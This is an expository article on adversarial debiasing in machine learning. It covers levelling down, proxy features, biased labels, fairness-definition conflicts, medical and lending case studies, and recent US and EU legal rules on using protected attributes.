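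The auditor can estimate what chance alone produces by repeatedly shuffling the sensitive attribute and retraining the attackers. A result within the shuffled range means only that these attackers detected nothing with this much data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) combines a nearly optimal attacker with a statistical test to reach a conclusion with a stated level of confidence.

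The audit should also cover several training runs, since one clean model is little evidence that the next will be clean. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes adversarial training on an artificial dataset with two features, where the first has the same distribution in both groups and the second almost always reveals the group. Keeping only the first feature would have produced a representation from which attackers could do no better than chance at predicting the group, but adversarial training rarely found such a representation in 100 runs with different random seeds.

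## Who bears the cost, and what unfairness remains?

A model can pass such an audit and still treat people unfairly. Its rates may be equal because men do worse rather than because women do better. It may also rank women by irrelevant features, repeat errors in the training labels or put a smaller group, such as black women, at a disadvantage.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making one group worse off without making another better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is common because most fairness definitions require equal rates without specifying how high the rates should be. For example, demographic parity holds whenever a model selects the same share of each group, whether that share is 0% or 100%. Developers then look for the most accurate model that meets the definition. They lose the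 least accuracy by changing the model's least confident decisions in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can relabel uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, they can close it only by relabelling some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

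In the Adult data, levelling down can preserve much more accuracy than levelling up. Suppose a program randomly changes the ordinary model's decisions until high-earning women and men have the same true positive rate. To raise women's rate to men's, it must select 18.4% of the women the model rejected, which lowers overall accuracy from 86.0% to 81.0%. To lower men's rate to women's, it must reject 13.0% of the men the model selected, which lowers accuracy only to 84.9%. Both changes would reduce accuracy less if the program chose people by score, but a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would probably still lower men's rate.

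The 2018 model did much the same for high earners, recognizing 222 fewer men and only two more women. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for demographic parity when they compared an ordinary neural network with networks debiased by five methods. On the Adult data, four of the five methods, including adversarial debiasing, relied heavily on moving men into the low-income class.

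In image classification, every group can end up worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained networks to recognize attributes such as glasses or a smile in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives true positive rates averaged over 13 attributes. The first two rows show results from a separate network for each attribute, and the other three show results from one network for all attributes.

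| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| Penalty on the gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary training, shared network | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 points |
| Adversary, shared network | 59.6% | 40.7% | 18.9 points |
| Separate output layer for each sex, shared network | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 points |

The penalty closed most of the gap by making recognition worse for both groups. The adversary also made recognition worse for both groups, but it widened the gap. This adversary acted on the network's inner representation and was not the 2018 method. The method in the last row shows that levelling down is avoidable, although it slightly lowered overall accuracy for both groups.

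Zietlow and colleagues explain that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so both groups' error rates are close to zero during training and a constraint on those rates has almost nothing to correct. The gap between the groups appears on new images, where anything that makes the network worse overall can also shrink the gap. This explanation does not apply to the 2018 Adult experiment, because the logistic regression used there makes many mistakes on its training data.

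### When a lower rate is the intended correction

A lower rate for the better-off group can be necessary or even beneficial. If a bank can fund only a fixed number of loans, each additional loan to a woman leaves one fewer for men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and object to losses that do not make another group's gain possible. A lower false positive rate may also be an improvement in itself, for example if it means fewer loans to people who cannot repay them.

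The 2018 model selects 195 more women than the ordinary model but 386 fewer men, so about half of the places men lost went unfilled. A limited number of places would therefore justify only part of the change. A lender with a fixed number of loans could fill the remaining 191 places by lowering the threshold, but would then need to check the error rates again.

Whether a change is a correction therefore depends on the purpose of the decision and which mistakes do more harm. The gap between groups alone cannot show this, so developers should report each group's rates before and after debiasing. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose a minimum acceptable rate for each group, such as the share of cancers that a screening system must find, but the 2018 update rule does not enforce one.

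### Treatment by proxy

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to methods that use the sensitive attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. Such a model can adjust its selection rates only through features correlated with the attribute, which may be irrelevant to the task.

They simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. On average, the women have 5 years of work experience and the men 11. Past employers considered only experience, and applicants with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired. The women also have longer hair, averaging 17.5 on a scale from 0 to 35, compared with 7.8 for the men. (The printed formulas give longer hair to the more experienced group, which must be a slip, so the figures here follow the description in words.)

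A fairness method that did not receive sex as an input raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

The method in this test had no adversary, but it is possible to work out what adversarial debiasing would do. Suppose the goal is demographic parity, the predictor's log-odds are a weighted sum of experience and hair length, and the adversary is a logistic regression on those log-odds. The adversary gains nothing from them only if their average is the same for women and men. With a weight of 1 on experience and b on hair length, this requires

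5 + 17.5b = 11 + 7.8b,

which gives b ≈ 0.62. The predictor must therefore treat each unit of hair length as worth 0.62 years of experience, or else ignore both features and give everyone the same score. Without sex as an input, the objection applies in full.

If sex is one of the predictor's inputs, the predictor can add 6 to every woman's log-odds and ignore hair. The averages are again equal, and the predictions are better, because hair length adds no information once experience and sex are known.

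| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Log-odds without sex as an input | Log-odds with sex as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 12 years | 5 | 15.1 | 18 |
| Second woman | 8 years | 20 | 20.4 | 14 |
| First man | 12 years | 5 | 15.1 | 12 |
| Second man | 8 years | 20 | 20.4 | 8 |

The less experienced woman ranks above the more experienced one when sex is not an input, but when it is, the order within each sex follows experience. In principle, the 2018 rule should find this second solution, because the part of g that survives the projection still pushes the weight on hair towards zero. The negative weight in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on simulated data is the same kind of adjustment. The objection is therefore much weaker against the published experiments than against versions that leave the attribute out, although imperfect training could still leave some weight on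 proxies.

Lipton and colleagues' argument concerns selection rates and does not directly cover equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the problem in their example would be smaller but would remain. Hired women and hired men differ by roughly two years of experience rather than six, and so do rejected women and men. Adversarial training would therefore still credit each unit of hair length as about a quarter of a year of experience.

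Lipton and colleagues also studied about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. They simulated past discrimination by changing some admitted women's labels to rejections, then applied the same fairness method. It changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model could favor fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning. This would put women who had entered male-dominated fields at a disadvantage.

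Sometimes the other features reveal the attribute almost perfectly, and a network can then reconstruct it. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image networks with a penalty on the gap in selection rates. In 71 of 72 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to predict from the last hidden layer. Adding a multiple of the predicted sex to an ordinary network's output could also approximate the decisions of a network trained with the penalty. The networks trained with the penalty in effect used different thresholds for women and men, although sex was not an input when they made their decisions.

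Lohaus and colleagues did not test adversarial methods. They do not expect the same result from methods that remove the attribute from the representation, but the 2018 method removes it only from the score, so this exception does not apply to it.

Lipton and colleagues propose using the attribute openly to set a separate threshold for each group. They prove that, for the same selection rates, the best separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any model that does not use the attribute. Separate thresholds preserve the ranking within each group, and a developer can choose them so that no woman loses a positive decision. However, the law may forbid using the attribute openly, which is one reason methods that do not use it exist.

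### Labels that are themselves biased

Equalized odds assumes that the recorded labels are correct. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, but past managers marked 25 of the women as unqualified. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has no recorded errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds even though it rejects a quarter of the qualified women. The adversary cannot detect this because it already receives the recorded labels, and the model's scores give it no further information.

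With demographic parity, the adversary does not receive the label, so training would work against this difference in selection rates even if the women really were less often qualified. Choosing between the two definitions therefore requires a judgment about where the difference comes from, which cannot be made from the training data alone.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested an adversary on deliberately biased labels. The adversary used gradient reversal without the projection. Their networks outlined objects in images, and they scored them by the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines. In one test, they shrank the training outlines for half of the women's faces and left the men's unchanged. The adversary widened the gap in overlap between men and women from 5.5 to 6.7 percentage points and slightly lowered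 average overlap, both measured against the correct outlines.

On photographs of skin lesions, they assigned looser outlines to half of the images of darker skin. The adversary narrowed the gap from 19.6 to 13.9 points, but average overlap fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. Since both the gap and the average fell, results for lighter skin must have worsened. Together, the two tests give no reason to expect an adversary to correct biased labels reliably.

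Biased labels also distort the evaluation. When Parikh and colleagues increased the share of women's faces with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the true gap under ordinary training grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. Measured against the biased labels, the gap seemed to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so a developer with only those labels would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

Their own method keeps the information about group membership. The network learns how the labelling style differs between groups, then predicts everyone's outlines in the style of the more reliable group. This cut the gap for faces to 0.5 points and raised average overlap from 93.1% to 96.8%. But someone must identify a group whose labels are reliable, and in hiring or lending there may be none.

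### Why calibration conflicts with equalized odds

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability in every group. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% of the women and 70% of the men should be high earners. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that calibration conflicts with equalized odds, citing a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

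A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of high earners and b the average score of everyone else. Under equalized odds, both averages are the same for women and men. If a share p of a group are high earners, the group's average score is pa + (1 − p)b, and calibration requires this to equal p. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a).

The right side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, with a = 1 and b = 0, where the right side is undefined.

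The same conflict affects decisions. Classifier A, from the earlier invented example, satisfies equalized odds. It selects 35 women, of whom 20 are high earners, and 50 men, of whom 40 are. Its positive decisions are correct for 57% of the selected women and 80% of the selected men. A lender who knew this would have a reason to trust the model's positive decisions about women less, even though its error rates are the same for both groups.

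In the 2018 Adult experiment, equalizing the error rates also made positive decisions much less reliable for women than for men. Better training would not remove this conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability unless it made the predictions perfect.

One reply is that in a fair world both groups would have the same share of positive labels, so the definitions would not conflict. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) describes such a world, in which the sensitive attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, and uses assumptions about cause and effect to transform real data to resemble it. But a bank that wants to know who will repay a loan needs predictions about the real world, where past discrimination may have affected people's ability to repay.

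### Parity for each attribute but not for combinations

A model can select women and men at equal rates, and white and black people at equal rates, while treating one combination of sex and race much worse. In this invented example, each of the four combinations has 100 people.

| | White | Black | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 selected | 20 selected | 40% |
| Men | 20 selected | 60 selected | 40% |
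| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | |

An adversary that used these decisions to predict sex alone or race alone would do no better than chance. An adversary that predicted the four combinations of sex and race would detect the gap of 40 percentage points. In real data, some combinations are rare and contribute little to the adversary's average loss, so it may learn to detect differences in their treatment slowly or not at all.

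Adding the second attribute does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 methods on five datasets, four types of model and three fairness measures. When adversarial debiasing considered both attributes, the largest gap between any two combinations of them shrank in 36.7% of these scenarios, compared with 90.0% for reweighting. On average, adversarial debiasing reduced the largest gap in selection rates by 0.4 percentage points and increased the largest gap in true positive rates by 4.6 points.

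When adversarial debiasing targeted only one attribute, fairness for the other worsened in 64.2% of scenarios, compared with an average of 57.5% for all 11 methods. Fairness worsened less often on datasets where the same people tended to be privileged on both attributes. Targeting both attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than targeting one, so accuracy is a weak reason to leave one out.

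### Whose decisions change

Two debiased models with the same accuracy and the same gap between groups may still make different decisions about the same people. Krco and colleagues tuned several methods to similar accuracy and fairness on five datasets, then listed the people for whom each method's decision differed from the ordinary model's. Fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

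They also trained each method ten times. The table shows how many decisions changed when the goal was demographic parity.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing: average run | 11.6% | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing: every run | 4.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Separate thresholds: average run | 8.6% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Separate thresholds: every run | 8.5% | 13.5% | 2.7% |

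With adversarial debiasing on COMPAS, about one person in six received a different decision in a typical run, but only one in 66 did in all ten runs. The thresholds affected mostly the same people each time. Part of this difference arises because adversarial debiasing trains a new model, and retraining a neural network changes some decisions even without an adversary, whereas the thresholds adjust an existing model. The people affected are still subject to chance, since a random seed can determine who gets a loan.

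Debiasing changed at least 3.6% of the decisions in the Adult test set. Zhang and colleagues published only totals for each group, and the net changes among high-earning and low-earning women and men add up to 581 people. The true figure is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions within a group cancel out in the totals.

Averaging the scores from several runs would make individual decisions more stable. However, even if each run's scores are independent of sex, their average may not be, so developers would need to test the average as well.

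Individual fairness, a separate definition, requires similar people to receive similar predictions. In a common version, the difference between two people's predictions can be at most a constant times the difference between their features, excluding the sensitive attribute. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) explains that equal group rates may require treating similar people differently. The debiased model for the simulated data does this whenever it gives two people with the same test result different scores because they belong to different groups.

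Whether it is unfair to give different scores to people with equal test results depends on what counts as similar. If one group had less access to good schools, equal results may hide unequal ability, and different scores could be the more accurate way to treat similar people alike. If the test measures both groups equally well, the person with the lower score has a reasonable complaint. The adversary receives no information that could distinguish these cases, so whoever chooses the group fairness definition decides the question before training starts.

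## Where has it been applied, and what data and legal permission does it need?

Researchers have tried adversarial debiasing on medical records, X-rays, loan applications and satellite images. None of the studies below used a debiased model to make live decisions, and none is known to have used the projection term. To train a model with this method, an organization needs each person's sensitive attribute, which it may never have recorded or may need legal permission to use.

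### Heart disease

US doctors use estimates of a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. The standard formulas are less accurate for some groups than for others. For *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018), Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues trained neural networks on the records of 250,509 Stanford patients, of whom 3,388 later had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease. To aim for equalized odds, they gave the adversary the predictor's log-odds and the true outcome. The predictor minimized L_P − αL_A, which is gradient reversal.

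They trained one ordinary model and three debiased ones, one each for race (six categories), sex, and age (four groups). The table shows how much error rates varied between groups, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.773.

| Sensitive attribute | Variation in false negative rates | Variation in false positive rates | AUC after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
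| Race | 0.27 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.742 |
| Sex | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.743 |
| Age | 0.35 → 0.04 | 0.93 → 0.52 | 0.694 |

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that both error rates varied much less across groups after debiasing, but false positive rates varied more across racial groups. The improvement in false negative rates may also be less than it seems. The study counted patients as high-risk at a score of 7.5%, a threshold from guidelines on ten-year risk. Average follow-up was under three years and only 1.35% of patients had an event, so few patients would reach that score. A model that put almost everyone below the threshold would miss almost every future case in every group, so its false negative rates would barely vary between groups. The published tables give the variation but not the rates, so they do not rule this out.

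The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. Pfohl and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the predicted risks may just have moved closer to the average, since predicting the average risk for every patient would score about 0.0133.

### COVID-19 screening

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a model to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 using routine blood tests and vital signs. The training data covered 115,658 patient visits to Oxford hospitals, 701 of them by infected patients. They tested the model on 72,223 patients from a later period in Oxford and from three other hospital groups in England. They trained the adversary to predict ethnicity from the model's score and the true label.

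They worried that the predictor might start off in the wrong direction, so they added a term to its loss:

L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the predictor's weights is

(1 + 1/L_A) g − (α + L_P/L_A²) h.

This is gradient reversal with weights that change during training. The weights depend on the sizes of the two losses, not on the angle between g and h, so a step can still help the adversary.

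The table shows the standard deviation of each rate across ethnic groups, in percentage points.

| Test hospitals | Infected patients | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, later period | 2,012 | 3.87 → 2.24 | 5.74 → 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 3.61 → 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 5.10 → 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64 → 9.54 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

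Debiasing changed AUC by at most 0.01. Outside Oxford, it reduced the spread in true positive rates by only 0.1 points at each site. In Bedfordshire, even the original spread is mostly noise because only 36 of the patients there were black. If they were infected as often as everyone else, about four had COVID-19, and one more correct diagnosis would raise their true positive rate by about 25 points.

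In a second experiment the adversary predicted which hospital group a patient had attended. The spread between hospitals fell from 2.0 to 1.7 points in true positive rates and from 5.3 to 4.8 points in false positive rates. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the experiment did not test whether the model would work at a new hospital. The Oxford group had already trained reinforcement-learning models for the screening task and used them as a benchmark for the adversarial ones. Its journal paper on the reinforcement-learning approach, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), appeared four months after the adversarial study.

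### Does fairness survive a change of hospital?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. They tested them on other X-rays from Boston and on five other collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Each network was trained to detect one of three conditions or the absence of any finding. The fairness gap was the difference between groups in the rate of errors that could delay treatment, such as missing a disease. Two of the six training methods, including the domain-adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, used an adversary on the hidden layer.

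In the Boston data, several methods closed most of the fairness gap with little loss of AUC, but a small gap there did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on the outside data. In three more, the relationship between the two gaps was positive but weak.

Using a model at a new hospital can create a gap in error rates between groups. One network was trained on X-rays from California to recognize images without findings. It wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost equal rates, but on the Boston images this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

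Yang, Zhang and colleagues then compared ways for a developer with only the original data to choose a network. Choosing the network whose hidden layer revealed least about the sensitive attribute led to smaller gaps on outside datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six methods, the domain-adversarial one came closest to the fairest network available, on average across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. The p-values for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 results per method cannot produce a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, so the test must have treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as independent data.

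The finding is a problem for the 2018 method, which removes information from the score but does not try to remove it from the hidden layer. Working on the score is easier, but a network may reach a fair score because several patterns offset each other, and they can stop doing so when the patients or the equipment change. A hospital would therefore have to measure the gap again on its own patients. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to validate clinical AI on outside data.

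### Loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared credit-scoring models on 20,000 past applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The default rate within a year was 15.2%. Alcarva measured fairness by the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the other group's, and defined the disadvantaged group by a mix of ethnic and socioeconomic characteristics.

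| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The debiased model was fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression, which did not receive the sensitive attributes either. It also met the 0.8 yardstick. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than lenders assume. However, reweighting the training data reached a ratio of 0.85 while lowering AUC by 1.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the adversary. If both methods started from the same network, reweighting was the better choice as well as the simpler one. Alcarva's term "adversarial debiasing" could refer to either the 2018 rule or gradient reversal.

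A lender only observes whether people default on loans it made, so results on past loans may not hold for applicants it used to reject. Decisions about these applicants are the ones a fairness method is most likely to change.

In July 2026 the ACPR (2026), which supervises French banks and insurers, asked for examples of companies, in finance or elsewhere, that had set explicit fairness objectives for their algorithms. The request suggests that the ACPR had few documented cases, though it does not mean that lenders avoid such methods.

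### Errors that distort a later analysis

Adversarial debiasing also has a use unrelated to fairness between people. Researchers who study whether roads cause deforestation often predict tree cover from satellite images, then compare places near roads with places further away. If a model underestimates tree cover by 3 percentage points near roads and overestimates it by 2 points elsewhere, the comparison exaggerates the loss near roads by 5 points, and using more images will not correct the error.

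*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* treats nearness to a road as the sensitive attribute Z. In a linear regression, the distortion is

Cov(Ŷ − Y, Z) / Var(Z),

so the predictor's errors must be uncorrelated with Z. The adversary has to work on the errors and not on the predictions. If it received only the predictions, as for demographic parity, training would also remove any real difference in tree cover, which is what the researchers want to measure.

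Researchers tested the method on satellite data for 20,621 places in West Africa where people had labelled the tree cover from detailed images. The objective was L_P − αL_A, again without the projection. In one simulation, they assigned the tree-cover labels at random, so that roads had no true effect, and made the satellite data artificially greener where roads were rarer. An ordinary model's predictions produced a false effect of roads, while the adversarial model's predictions recovered the true effect of zero.

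The case for an adversary is in one respect stronger here than in fairness, because a linear adversary is enough. Only a linear relationship between the errors and Z can distort a later linear regression. In fairness applications, a linear adversary can miss much of what a score reveals about sex.

A simpler remedy is to regress the errors on Z in the labelled sample and subtract the result from the estimated effect, which requires no retraining. According to the paper, this should work better than an adversary when there are very few labelled places. With more of them, the adversary can give a more precise estimate, because the correction adds its own uncertainty.

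### Missing, wrong and guessed attributes

The 2018 algorithm needs the protected attribute Z for every training record, and the developer also needs Z in the validation and test data to measure the gap between groups. If some training records lack Z, a program could still use them for the prediction gradient g and compute the adversary's gradient h from the rest. Beutel and colleagues had some success with as few as 500 people of known sex. But computing h this way assumes that people with a recorded attribute resemble those without one.

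Medical records often lack a patient's race or ethnicity. In the Stanford records, 12% of patients had no recorded race, and only 0.5% of these patients had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% in the other race categories. Pfohl and colleagues treated "unknown" as a sixth category. The ordinary model's scores for the five known categories were fairly well aligned, so the adversary mostly detected patients in the unknown category. Training moved the scores of the unknown category towards those of the others, but made the scores of the five known categories less well aligned with each other. Yang, Soltan and colleagues also kept patients of unstated ethnicity, who made up 18% of the infected patients in their training data, and suspect that vague categories weakened their adversary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues dropped patients with missing attributes, so their results do not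 cover those patients.

Even complete records may contain too few people with a given true label in some groups. The COVID-19 training data included only 25 infected black patients and 22 infected South Asian patients.

Random errors in Z hide part of the gap. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the selection-rate gap by recorded sex equals the true gap multiplied by

P(woman | recorded as a woman) − P(woman | recorded as a man).

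Suppose the Adult data recorded the wrong sex for a random 10% of people. With one third women, the measured gap would be 0.77 times the true gap, so the ordinary model's gap of 17 percentage points would look like 13. Among high earners, of whom only 15% are women, the factor is 0.60, because the same error rate shrinks the gap more when one group is rarer. The goal of training stays the same, since the measured gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero, but the adversary has a weaker signal to learn from.

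Guessing a protected attribute is more dangerous, because the errors follow a pattern. When US analysts have no data on race, they commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates it from a person's surname and address. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, objects to this practice in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, citing criticism of BISG's high error rates for racial minorities.

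In an invented example, a lender trains an adversary on such guesses for 100 black and 100 white applicants.

| | Guessed black | Guessed white | True selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 29 of 60 selected | 14 of 40 selected | 43% |
| White applicants | 6 of 10 selected | 51 of 90 selected | 57% |
| Selection rate by guess | 50% | 50% | |

The adversary detects no gap in these decisions, but the true rates differ by 14 points. The predictor closed the apparent gap by raising scores for certain surnames and neighborhoods, which helped white applicants who lived there but not black applicants who lived elsewhere. An audit that used the same guesses would also miss the true gap.

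### Lending law in the United States

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without a legitimate justification. Adversarial debiasing works against differences in outcomes, so liability for disparate impact gives lenders a legal reason to use it, although the federal government largely removed that reason in 2026.

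The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the changes took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the new rule states that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the changes. In June the Department of Justice's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the act. In August the FTC announced it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the act. It also modified some obligations in three earlier settlements that relied on statistical evidence of disparate impact.

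The law remains unsettled. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They challenge the end of disparate-impact liability, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, and new restrictions on credit programs for disadvantaged groups. In September, 14 state attorneys general, including those of California and New York, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains valid and that federal agencies cannot rewrite acts of Congress or state law. The FTC acknowledges that its own statement does not override state law. A lender that operates nationally may therefore still be liable for unequal outcomes in some states.

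The same lender has to avoid disparate treatment everywhere. The predictor in the 2018 Adult experiment received sex as an input, so it could score two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their sex. This would expose a lender to a disparate treatment claim. Withholding sex from the predictor removes the most obvious problem, but training still adjusts the model to change how groups fare. The FTC objects to "racial balancing" in general terms, and it is unclear how a court would treat a model trained against an adversary.

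### The European rule on sensitive data

In the European Union, a developer first needs permission to use the protected attribute. Data protection law specially protects some personal data, including ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the arguments for and against an exception for debiasing. The argument for it is that organizations struggle to detect and correct discrimination without one. The arguments against it are that merely storing such data carries risks, that companies could abuse the exception, and that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can build a fair system.

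The EU's AI Act has contained an exception from the start, and a 2026 amendment replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, in force since July 27. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, may use specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

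- other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use of the data, secures it and controls who has access;
- no other party receives or accesses it;
- the provider deletes it once the bias has been corrected or its retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the provider's records explain why using it was necessary.

Article 4a extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require this wider group to look for bias. The main obligations for high-risk systems will apply only from 2027 or 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

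Article 4a permits uses such as training an adversary on ethnicity, but two of its conditions make the result harder to check. A developer who has deleted the data would have to collect ethnicity again to measure the gap when the applicants change. The ban on access by others makes it difficult to bring in an outside auditor.

The deletion rule is hard to follow when a predictor takes ethnicity as an input, because the model needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use. European and US rules thus both favor a version of the method that uses the attribute in training but withholds it from the finished model. That version has to rely on proxies for the attribute, like the hiring model that gave higher scores to applicants with long hair.
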